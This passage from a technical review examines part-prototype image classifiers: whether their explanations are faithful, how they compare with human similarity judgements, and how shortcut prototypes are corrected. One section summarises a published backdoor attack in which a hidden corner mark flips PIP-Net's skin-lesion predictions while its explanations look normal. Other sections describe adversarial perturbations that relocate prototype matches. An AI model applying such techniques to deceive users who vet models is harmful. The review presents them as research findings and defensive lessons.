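A large activation change proves that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not that they contributed much to the original score, because the procedure searches for the most damaging changes. A small change is weaker evidence, since a different search might have found a larger one. Gradient descent has particular difficulty with scores that have levelled off near their maximum, as softmax scores can.

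#### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy that works with any part-prototype network that computes a map of similarity scores. During training, each photograph goes through the network twice. After the first pass, the program picks a random prototype of the correct species and blacks out everything outside the top 10% of its enlarged map. It then runs the masked photograph through the network and compares the prototype's two similarity maps, s and s̄:

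L_align = ‖s − s̄‖₂

The loss is zero if hiding the surroundings leaves the map unchanged. A second measure is to hide random rectangles in half of the training photographs. Each of these photographs gets one to six rectangles, each 10% to 50% of the photograph's width and height. The program fills the rectangles with grey or with random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels.

Sacha and colleagues report that the best combinations of these measures reduce misalignment in existing networks. The benchmark is a reasonable test of them because it uses subtle changes absent from the network's training, rather than black masks or rectangles. A builder who adopts the loss should measure accuracy again, since the surroundings that the network learns to ignore may have helped it classify.

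### Does a prototype keep to one part of the bird?

A prototype that represents a bird's head should highlight the head in other photographs too. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) test this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, using the 15 body parts marked in the bird dataset. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, they find the highest point of the enlarged map, centre a 72 by 72 pixel box on it, and record which marked parts fall inside.

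A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test photographs of a species, for example 24 out of 30. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. To measure stability, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The stability score is the percentage of photographs for which it does, averaged over all prototypes.

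Averaging their results over five backbones gives:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.9 | 23.6 | 71.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.2 | 57.6 | 79.1% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7 | 59.0 | 80.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6 | 60.1 | 81.4% |
| TesNet | 54.8 | 63.4 | 83.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 65.9 | 69.2 | 84.7% |

Only about a quarter of ProtoPNet's prototypes consistently match the same part of the bird, so Chen and colleagues' examples of prototypes that always match the albatross's head are not typical.

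All three columns rise together, which is evidence against the idea that better explanations always reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern within ProtoPNet, where species with more consistent prototypes have higher accuracy. They argue that a network will make mistakes if it compares a head with a belly.

The pattern does not show that raising one score raises the other. Later designs also benefit from better training, which could improve every score. Accuracy can also rise by itself. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoTree reaches 82.2%, about 11 points above its average in the table, while its consistency is 16.4. In PixPNet, higher consistency can come with lower accuracy. The version with VGG13 cut at the fourth pooling step scores 66.9 for consistency and 75.3% for accuracy, while the most accurate version scores 56.4 and 81.8%.

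#### Keeping positions intact in deep layers

Huang and colleagues' own network adds two changes to an improved ProtoPNet. The first lets each species' total depend only on its own prototypes. The second deals with localisation, using the fact that early layers have small receptive fields and preserve positions better. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of cells in an early layer and does the same in the last layer. A loss then penalises differences between the two sets of similarities:

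L_align = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ max(|tᵢⱼ(deep) − tᵢⱼ(shallow)| − 0.1, 0)

N is the number of cells, and tᵢⱼ is the similarity between cells i and j. If the head and the branch look different in the early layer, their cells should also differ in the last layer.

The first change raised consistency by an average of 11.0 points across the five backbones, and the second added another 3.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the last layer, not from better localisation. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this network omits projection, so its prototypes do not correspond to training patches.

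#### What the scores leave out

Consistency and stability measure whether the highlighted region stays on the same part, but not whether the pixels in that region produced the score. Changing only the method used to locate the region can change the result considerably. For the same PixPNet network, with VGG13 cut at the fifth pooling step, consistency is 67.0 with the receptive-field map and 43.7 with the enlarged map.

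The box is also large, covering about a tenth of the photograph, and several of the marked parts, such as the beak, crown, forehead, eyes and throat, lie close together on the head. A prototype that highlights different parts of the head in different photographs can therefore count as consistent. A network whose ten prototypes per species all represent the head could score 100, so consistency cannot detect prototype collapse.

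### Purity and the size of the grid

Purity is a similar measure without the 80% threshold. Nauta and colleagues, quoted by Elhadri and colleagues, define it as the fraction of a prototype's image patches "that have overlap with the same ground-truth object part". If seven out of ten of a prototype's patches show the beak, its purity is 0.7, but the consistency score would count that rate as a failure.

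On the training photographs of birds, Janusz and colleagues list an average purity of 0.13 for ProtoTree, 0.35 for ProtoPool, 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.47 for ProtoQuant and 0.92 for PIP-Net. But PIP-Net's feature map has 28 by 28 cells, while the others' maps typically have 7 by 7. PIP-Net's cells are 8 pixels apart, so the centre of the nearest cell can miss the middle of a beak by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically. In a 7 by 7 map, the cells are 32 pixels apart and the centre can be off by up to 16 pixels each way, which on a small bird can be enough to miss the beak altogether.

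When Janusz and colleagues trained PIP-Net with a 7-by-7 grid, its purity fell to 0.35. They call this a fair comparison with ProtoQuant, but they also froze all but the last stage of the backbone, whereas the original PIP-Net retrains it. The coarse grid and the frozen layers may both have lowered purity. Retraining the whole backbone with the coarse grid would separate their effects, which this experiment cannot do.

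Purity scores are therefore comparable only between networks with the same grid and the same method of drawing patches. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) presents an open-source library that applies 22 measures uniformly to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The library locates prototypes by tracing the similarity score back through the layers instead of enlarging the grid, so its results may differ from those in papers that enlarge the grid.

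### Removing parts from artificial birds

The part-based scores do not measure how the network's output would change if the bird had no beak. Researchers cannot easily remove a beak from a photograph, and covering it with a grey square creates an unnatural image, which may itself affect the network. FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth presented in 2023, avoids this problem because software draws the birds from separate parts. A researcher can render the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls, and compare that drop with the importance the explanation gave the beak.

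Janusz and colleagues include FunnyBirds among their tests of ProtoQuant. FunnyBirds can detect when an explanation highlights a part the network ignores or omits one it depends on. However, the network must first be trained on cartoon birds, so the result describes how a design behaves on simple, clean images. A network trained on photographs with leaves and branches may behave differently.

### Do the prototypes shown settle the prediction?

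Even if every highlighted region is correct, the displayed prototypes may not be enough to explain the decision. ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists the best matches for the predicted species, but a rival species could in principle have scored higher on prototypes that the list omits. An abductive latent explanation instead lists enough facts about the latent patches to guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of everything it leaves out. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends these explanations from ProtoPNet to other designs.

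The simplest version lists prototypes from the highest score down until the prediction is certain. Every prototype not yet on the list must score between the minimum, which is 0 for ProtoPNet, and the lowest score on the list. Suppose species A has two prototypes that score 6 and 4, species B has two that score 3 and 2, and all the weights are 1. After the first entry, A's total is at least 6, but B's could be as high as 12. After the second, A's total is 10 and B's is at most 8, so the list is complete.

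On birds, the average list contained 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. The usual ten prototypes are therefore far too few to guarantee a typical ProtoPNet prediction. PIP-Net's lists are shorter because most of its weights are zero and none are negative, so few unlisted prototypes can affect the result. List lengths also vary widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 218 for ProtoPNet and 38 for PIP-Net.

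These lists are longer than they would need to be if the method knew which combinations of scores can occur. It assumes the worst about every unlisted prototype at once, although no real photograph may produce such a combination. Soria and colleagues also test versions that use geometry to rule some combinations out. If d is the ordinary distance, z a latent patch and p and q two prototypes, then:

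|d(p, q) − d(z, p)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(p, q) + d(z, p)

Knowing how far a patch is from one prototype therefore limits how far it can be from another. But the two geometric versions have to list pairs of patches and prototypes. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the version that needed fewer pairs still listed 1,349 on average and took about 41 minutes per photograph. For TesNet, neither version finished within the time limit.

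A list of 314 prototypes or 1,349 pairs is too long for people to read, but its length shows how much a short explanation leaves undetermined. The guarantee also covers only the step from latent patches to the prediction, so the boxes can still be in the wrong place even when the list is complete.

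## Checking the network's similarity against human judgement

Even when the highlighted region is correct, the explanation that one patch looks like another is useful only if the network's similarity score corresponds to how similar the patches look to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state the requirement that a ProtoPNet should score two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human.

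The network's similarity scores can disagree with human judgement in two ways. Two patches can get a high score but look unrelated, so the user sees a match that makes no sense. Or two patches can look the same but get very different scores, which means the score depends on something the user cannot see. Perfect agreement is too strict a requirement, since people disagree among themselves about what looks alike, and a rare odd match would not make the explanations useless. It matters to users how often the scores and human judgement disagree, and whether those disagreements are visible.

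### Why training gives no reason to expect agreement

ProtoPNet learns from species labels and distances between vectors, and no term in its loss includes human judgements of similarity. If only one species in the dataset had a yellow bill and yellow feet, a backbone that gave both parts the same feature vector could satisfy the cluster and separation terms just as well as one that gave them different vectors. A prototype of the bill would then match the feet. Projection makes the prototype equal to one real patch, but it doesn't control which other patches are close to it.

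Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) also point out, in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, that a network can classify a photograph correctly even if the photograph barely resembles the prototypes of its own class, as long as it is closer to them than to those of other classes. They trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals with seven prototypes in total. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

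The network's similarity scores probably agree with human judgement to some extent, because a backbone trained on ordinary photographs tends to give similar vectors to patches with similar colours and textures. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototypes make decisions understandable in many cases. But the agreement is a by-product of training, so researchers need to measure it.

### Moving a head to the stomach

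Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on birds with three backbones and tried to break the equivalence in both directions. In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would maximise:

mean score in the target cells − mean score in the original cells

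The target might be the bird's stomach. Each pixel could change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, a change people cannot see. In the published examples, the head prototype then matches the stomach with a high score, and the network still names the right species.

To find out how often this works, they attacked 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. They counted an attack as a success if at least one prototype moved to any other cell, even a neighbouring one. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Because the criterion is generous, these rates don't show that almost every head prototype can be moved to the stomach.

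One altered photograph shows two ways the network's similarity scores can disagree with human judgement. The altered stomach gets a high score against a head that it does not resemble, and its score changes greatly after the alteration even though people cannot see the difference. However, ordinary photographs do not contain noise designed to fool a particular network. The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee resemblance, but it does not show how often ordinary matches look wrong.

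Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training photographs so that the network learns to resist it. The success rate fell to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34, but accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8% respectively. Few users would give up about 20 points of accuracy for a partial fix. The training was a fast version run for only ten epochs, so a more careful version might reduce accuracy less.

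### A difference that people can't see

The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of an attacker. This compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed every photograph of them (to 20% quality). They left photographs of the other 100 species unchanged and trained new ProtoPNets on the combined set.

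The similarity scores dropped sharply when these networks were given an uncompressed photograph of a species whose training photographs had been compressed. The bird looked the same to a person, and the network had matched its parts sensibly in the compressed version. In the three photographs examined closely, the top few prototypes also changed, so the scores did not all shrink in proportion.

| Backbone | Accuracy with the same compression as in training | Accuracy with no compression |
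|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate the effect. The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so the whole loss comes from about half of the images, where accuracy dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression as evidence of the species, but their explanations showed a matching head or wing.

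Hoffmann and colleagues created this shortcut deliberately, and an ordinary classifier would probably have learned it too. Their experiment is still the more worrying of the two for practice, because real datasets often combine images from different sources. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer images and another most of the healthy ones, the network could learn to rely on a difference between their scanners, as it did with compression. A doctor would then see a plausible match between two tumours, with no sign that the score came from the scanner difference.

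This problem has an easier remedy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species, accuracy on uncompressed photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most 1.9 points below the ordinary ProtoPNets. The scores became much steadier, though some differences remained. But builders can only do this for disturbances they have thought of.

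### Birds that look like cars

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes an attack on the prototypes themselves. ProtoViT, the transformer design with movable prototype parts, normally projects its prototypes onto patches of bird photographs. Baniecki and Biecek replaced each prototype with the closest features they could find in photographs of cars, then fine-tuned the network. The resulting model identifies birds by their similarity to cars. Replacing the bird prototypes lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best backbone, and from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the other two.

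In one explanation, the main evidence that a bird is a least auklet is its eye's similarity to a car's headlight, scored at 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes match black wings with black car doors, or blue feathers with blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people can convince themselves that such matches make sense, especially when they see only small crops.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks have an inherent flaw. Their result proves that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. It is weaker evidence about the prototypes in a normally trained network, because the final layer can do a lot to compensate for poor ones. Two thousand similarity scores can describe a bird's features in detail even if the reference points are arbitrary, much as the distances to enough arbitrary landmarks fix a position on a map. A retrained final layer can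 then use these scores to classify the species. Baniecki and Biecek themselves call for research that separates the effect of the similarities from that of the final weights.

PIP-Net has no projection step, so this swap doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked it with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the prediction whenever a small mark appears in a corner of the image. They retrained the network on marked medical images with the opposite label, and used PIP-Net's alignment loss to keep the features of each marked image close to those of the original. On photographs of skin lesions, the version with a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone lost 0.1 points of accuracy, but the mark reversed 91.0% of its predictions. The presence scores must change somewhat for the prediction to change, but the highlighted regions can look much as they did before.

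Both attacks require control over the trained network or its training. They matter most to someone who downloads a part-prototype network from a stranger and relies on its explanations to vet it.

In the same experiments, Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the low acceptance rates that PIP-Net's designers reported for unfamiliar images. Without any attack, their own networks, trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

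### What people accept

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people how ordinary matches looked to them. It reports 19 studies with 50 paid online participants each, 950 in total, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM explains an existing network after training, while BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

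In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the species, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The results for birds were:

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four |
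|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Participants may also have accepted wrong predictions because many were of closely related species. If a network mistakes one sparrow for another, the head it displays may look like the head in the photograph. Accepting a wrong prediction therefore doesn't prove that the person and the network disagree about similarity.

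ProtoPNet's explanations were somewhat informative, since participants accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so confusion about how decision trees work does not explain the small difference.

In the distinction task, GradCAM's heat maps helped people more than either prototype network did, which weakens the case that built-in explanations are easier to use. But the comparison is not quite even, because Kim and colleagues heavily simplified the prototype explanations after pilot tests. They showed ProtoPNet's matched patches but not its scores or weights, and asked participants to make only the last two decisions in the tree. With GradCAM, participants also did no better than chance when the network was wrong (26.4%).

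#### Reading the correlations

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair looked, and compared the ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, which means there was almost no linear relationship. This may be because the scores hardly varied. In one example from the study, reproduced by Elhadri and colleagues, ProtoTree's high scores all lie between 0.960 and 0.993. If most of the rated pairs had scores in such a narrow range, even a sensible similarity measure could show little correlation. Either way, users cannot tell good matches from bad ones by ProtoTree's scores.

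For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings, because its scores are not on the same scale from one image to the next. The rank correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. They report "no significant negative correlation" as evidence of a gap between people and the network, which implies that agreement would have produced a negative number. That would happen if, for instance, rank 1 meant the network's best match and a high rating meant close resemblance. On this reading, −0.52 suggests moderate agreement.

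The numbers are too uncertain to be conclusive. Both p-values are consistent with a sample of ten, where a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around −0.52 runs from roughly −0.87 to 0.16, which includes both close agreement and none. Elhadri and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a clear misalignment, which is a fair summary for ProtoTree but overstates the evidence on ProtoPNet.

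At the end of each study, participants said how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. By that standard, the better part-prototype networks give up little accuracy. But the participants were valuing explanations that had led them to accept most of the wrong predictions.

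### Comparing the matches of different designs

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE collects ratings on a fine scale with undefined steps, and people use such scales differently. They also object that it covers only two part-prototype networks on one dataset, shows ProtoPNet's overly broad rectangles, and hides the scores the network uses.

They add that HIVE's participants had no known expertise in telling 200 bird species apart. This objection is weaker, because Kim and colleagues chose birds so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

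In their own study, participants made choices instead of giving ratings. They first had to pass a qualifying test, and hidden check questions caught careless answers. Each question showed two pairs of pictures, each from a different method. A pair consisted of a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, with the most active area outlined rather than marked with a rectangle. In one version of the experiment, with 1,156 comparisons, participants had to choose the pair whose regions were more alike. In another, with 1,984, they could also answer "both" or "none". In a separate experiment, participants judged whether the prototype itself showed a recognisable and relevant part.

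The study covers birds, cars and the seven animal groups. SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet that encourages distinct, narrowly focused prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues included ACE as a baseline. It is a program that clusters image fragments by their features, not a classifier.

| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Match preferred to another method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 71.9% |
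| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 46.1% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | 51.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | 22.6% |

People accepted fewer than half of each method's matches, even though Davoodi and colleagues selected the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. The problem was clearest with ProtoTree, where people accepted 90% of the prototypes as pictures of a part but only 35% of the matches.

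The instructions may have lowered these figures a little. Participants were told to select the pair that was closer "than the other pair", so some may have chosen one pair when both were acceptable. But the experiment on prototypes used a similar format, and TesNet still scored 95% there. Networks with stronger backbones might also do better. All the networks tested used a ResNet-18 backbone, most had to reach only 70% accuracy, and ProtoPool reached only 49.5% on cars.

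TesNet was the only later design that did at least as well as the original ProtoPNet. In direct comparisons, people split almost evenly between the two (50.4% to 49.6% in ProtoPNet's favour). TesNet's 2.6-point lead in the column of acceptable matches is also within the margin of error, since each method appeared in only about 570 of the pairs.

Automatic measures give a different ranking. Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoPool keep to one part of the bird more consistently than ProtoPNet does, but people liked their matches less. A consistency score therefore can't replace asking people whether a match looks right.

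Davoodi and colleagues' last experiment seems to contradict HIVE. They showed participants the ten strongest matches behind a decision and asked which class the network had chosen. Participants answered correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's explanations and 92.9% of TesNet's, but for only 48.8% of those from ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

The two studies' results differ because of what participants were shown. Davoodi and colleagues printed a class number and a relative confidence beside each prototype, and used only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the decision. Participants could often find the answer by counting the numbers without looking at the pictures. In HIVE, participants had only the pictures, and they chose correctly 54.5% of the time. Together, the studies suggest that people can follow the network's arithmetic far more easily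 than they can see the similarity it is based on.

### Studies of newer networks

Most of the networks in these two studies date from 2021 or earlier. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, tested more recent ones with 120 participants. DisParQ learns part concepts from the features of a frozen vision transformer, without class labels, and assigns each location in the image to exactly one concept. Participants saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were correct 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, which builds its concepts on a model trained with text.

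Guessing would have given 25%, so people can partly predict where these networks will find a match. This is a better test than asking whether a match looks good, because participants commit to an answer before they learn what the network did. The task is also easier than judging real matches, since a person only has to rule out three alternatives. The study does not compare human ratings with the networks' similarity scores, so HIVE's question about the scores remains open for these models.

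DisParQ's lead fits the idea that class labels make the network's similarity match appearance less closely, but CFM came last even though its concepts don't use class labels either. The backbone and the rule of one concept per location probably matter too.

Other researchers have studied more than matches between photographs. *ProtoSSL* (2026) describes a study of heart recordings in which participants judged whether a prototype and a test recording matched convincingly, using questions adapted from Davoodi and colleagues. In *ProDG* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how closely artificially generated prototypes resembled the input image.

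### Aligning the similarity or describing it

Researchers have answered these criticisms in two ways. Some explain the similarity score better, and others change what the network counts as similar.

ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. If the patches show a red crown, a red wing and a red belly, a user can guess that the prototype stands for the colour. From the crown patch alone, the user would probably guess that it stands for the crown. Elhadri and colleagues point out that users still have to work out what the patches have in common. Showing more patches doesn't bring the network's similarity closer to human judgement. A set with no visible connection would still baffle users, but they would at least notice the problem, which a single well-chosen patch can hide.

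Perturbation tests help identify which property of an image produced the match. Nauta and colleagues alter one property, such as colour, and check how much the prototype's score changes. For example, if turning the image grey lowers the score from 5.0 to 1.5, but distorting its outlines lowers it only to 4.8, colour accounts for most of the score. These scores come from the network's own calculations. Elhadri and colleagues contrast this with captions from a language model, which can sound right without reflecting what the network did.

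A perturbation test is limited to the properties someone thinks to alter. Changing colour and shape would have missed the JPEG shortcut, which compressing the picture would have revealed at once. Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is in effect a perturbation test for compression. Like ProtoConcepts, these tests describe the network's similarity without changing it.

LucidPPN goes further by learning colour separately from shape and texture, instead of blending it into an unexplained total. A user who sees a strong colour match therefore knows what kind of resemblance to look for. However, Elhadri and colleagues note that shape and texture still have no explanation of their own. The separation aligns one aspect of similarity with a concept people use, but two shapes that match in the network can still look unrelated.

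Training can also align the network's similarity with human judgement directly, as PIP-Net's alignment loss and random JPEG compression do. Both make the network less sensitive to differences that people ignore, so patches that look the same are more likely to get the same score. Neither does much to prevent high scores for patches that look different. Correcting that requires information about what people consider different, which usually means asking them during or after training.

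### Testing a particular network

A builder can measure this correlation better than HIVE did for little money, since Kim and colleagues paid about $70 for a study with 50 participants. The pairs should come from the whole range of similarity scores, because a test that uses only the best matches cannot show whether pairs with lower scores look less similar to people. Several people should judge each pair without seeing its score. About 85 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

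One useful control, based on Baniecki and Biecek's car prototypes, is to take some of the pairs from a copy of the network whose prototypes are patches of unrelated objects, cropped so the objects are hard to recognise. If participants accept those matches about as often as the real ones, their approval is weak evidence that the network's similarity agrees with theirs.

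## Correcting bad prototypes after training

Some bad prototypes are easy to recognise, and a part-prototype network lets people remove them. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on a public collection of photographs to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. Half of the benign photographs contain an oval coloured patch for calibrating colour, but none of the malignant ones do. The network learned prototypes for these patches and used them as evidence that a lesion was benign.

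An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal this shortcut, because the test photographs had the same bias. Nauta and colleagues therefore tested the network on photographs of malignant lesions with coloured patches pasted in. It recognised only 9.1% of these lesions as malignant, compared with 67.0% without the patches.

They traced the shortcut to 43 prototypes and set their weights to zero without retraining. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly before and after this change.

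| Test photographs | Original network | Patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |

On the ordinary test set, the corrected network finds about 8 more of the 361 malignant lesions and raises about 27 more false alarms among the 2,736 benign ones. Overall accuracy falls slightly because benign lesions are much more common. Many doctors would accept that trade-off even if no patient ever had a coloured patch beside a malignant lesion.

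The repair is not quite complete, since pasting in a patch still lowers recognition of malignant lesions by 3.6 points. The patches may cover part of the lesion. Some remaining prototypes may also respond to skin next to a patch, because a latent patch can depend on pixels well outside its cell.

### Finding a shortcut

PIP-Net's skin-lesion model has 119 prototypes with a nonzero weight, so a person can look through all of them. A reviewer checks each prototype's best-matching patches for anything other than the lesion, then looks at whole photographs to see where that prototype responds. The reviewer can then alter the photographs, as with the pasted patches, to test whether the suspect prototypes change the prediction.

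Nauta and colleagues used a quicker method because masks marking the coloured patches already existed. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a mask. They had chosen this dataset because its bias was known, so the experiment is better evidence that people can remove a shortcut than that they can discover one.

A study of hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital found, by inspecting the prototypes, that 20 of the 42 supporting "fracture" responded only to one type of view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room when a patient cannot move, and immobile patients often have a broken hip. When these prototypes were disabled, the network gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view. It had no other evidence for those fractures, so removing the shortcut left it unable to make a prediction.

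A prototype can also reveal a mistake in the dataset. On ankle X-rays, one prototype for fractures showed casts and splints, which meant that the dataset included follow-up images it was supposed to exclude. Removing those images and training again is better than deleting the prototype, because the network can then learn other evidence.

### What this is worth in accuracy

In the skin-lesion results, disabling the patch prototypes lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on ordinary photographs and raises it by 56.6 points on malignant lesions with a patch. By a rough calculation, the corrected network would be more accurate overall in a clinic where malignant lesions with a patch made up more than about 1% of cases, if the clinic's other photographs resembled the test set. If using prototypes had lowered accuracy by a further three points compared with a plain network that relied on the same shortcut,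 the corrected network would still be more accurate than the plain one once these cases exceeded about 6%.

This is a good argument for accepting some loss of accuracy when the training data are likely to contain shortcuts, as medical data often are. The argument is weaker when the data are clean or errors matter little.

Builders can repair ordinary networks too. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work that retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images without the misleading correlation. But that method works only if someone already knows about the shortcut and has images without it. A list of prototypes can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, provided the shortcut is visible to a person. The list would not have revealed the JPEG compression shortcut in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, where the prototypes showed ordinary heads and wings.

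### ProtoPDebug: forbidding a prototype from returning

Setting a bad prototype's weight to zero works only if the network isn't trained further. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that if a builder deletes a bad prototype and resumes training, another prototype can learn the same shortcut. Freezing the remaining prototypes and refitting the last layer prevents this. But a network with a strong shortcut may have learned little else, as happened with the hip X-rays, and its accuracy will then be poor.

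Their method, ProtoPDebug, keeps a record of what people have rejected and uses it during further training:

1. For each prototype, show a person the training photographs where it scores highest, with the matching region highlighted.
2. If a region shows something irrelevant, cut it out and add its features to a forbidden set, either for one class or for all of them. If a region is especially good, add it to a set of features to keep.
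3. Train the network further with two extra loss terms.
4. Show people the new prototypes, and repeat until they find nothing to reject.

The extra terms use ProtoPNet's similarity score, written here as s(p, f) for a prototype p and a stored region f. With C classes:

forgetting loss = (1/C) Σ_c max(own prototypes p, forbidden f) s(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/C) Σ_c min(own prototypes p, kept f) s(p, f)

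The forgetting loss finds the closest match in each class between a prototype and a forbidden region, and pushes the two apart. Bontempelli and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸ in the similarity score, so a prototype identical to a forbidden region scores 18.4, while one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. On birds, they multiply the loss by 100, which heavily penalizes prototypes that return to a forbidden region.

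The remembering loss pulls together the worst-matching pair of prototype and region that people want to keep, so it is lowest when every prototype of a class resembles every kept region. If people keep both a head and a wing, the loss draws the head prototype towards the wing and vice versa, which could cause prototype collapse. Bontempelli and colleagues did not need this loss on birds, and on X-rays they used it only in the last round, with a weight of 0.01.

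#### Results on birds and X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and added a coloured square to the training photographs of three. The test photographs had no squares. ProtoPDebug forbids a marked square wherever it appears, and with one marked example per colour it performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. The correction method in IAIA-BL, Barnett and colleagues' mammogram network, penalises prototypes for responding outside regions that a person has outlined in individual photographs. This method fell short of the clean network even with outlines for every training photograph.

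The next test used real backgrounds, such as sea, sky and branches, and the five species for which the background misled ProtoPNet most. Groups of ten untrained online participants judged whether each highlighted region showed part of the bird. The program treated a region as background if at least eight of the ten said it did not. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time.

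After two corrections, the participants accepted every prototype. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with two species gaining 0.26 each and another only 0.01. The share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%. One species acquired a new shortcut, a sea prototype, only after the first correction, so one round of feedback would not have been enough.

The human effort was small because the network was small. Ten prototypes with five images each take one person about five minutes per round. At the same pace, the 2,000 prototypes of a full ProtoPNet for birds would take almost 17 hours per person per round, or a total of 167 hours for ten people.

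For chest X-rays, the network trained on 7,640 images to tell COVID-19 cases from images without any disease. The researchers judged the prototypes themselves, looking at ten images for each. Three corrections raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still too low for a clinic.

Bontempelli and colleagues switched off projection in these experiments because it tended to move prototypes back towards the shortcuts. The corrected prototypes are therefore not equal to patches of training images. A builder who needs them to be would have to project them afterwards and check that the shortcuts have not returned. The results are F1 scores on tasks chosen for their strong shortcuts, so they do not show how much a correction would reduce ordinary accuracy on all 200 species.

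### R3: learning what people prefer

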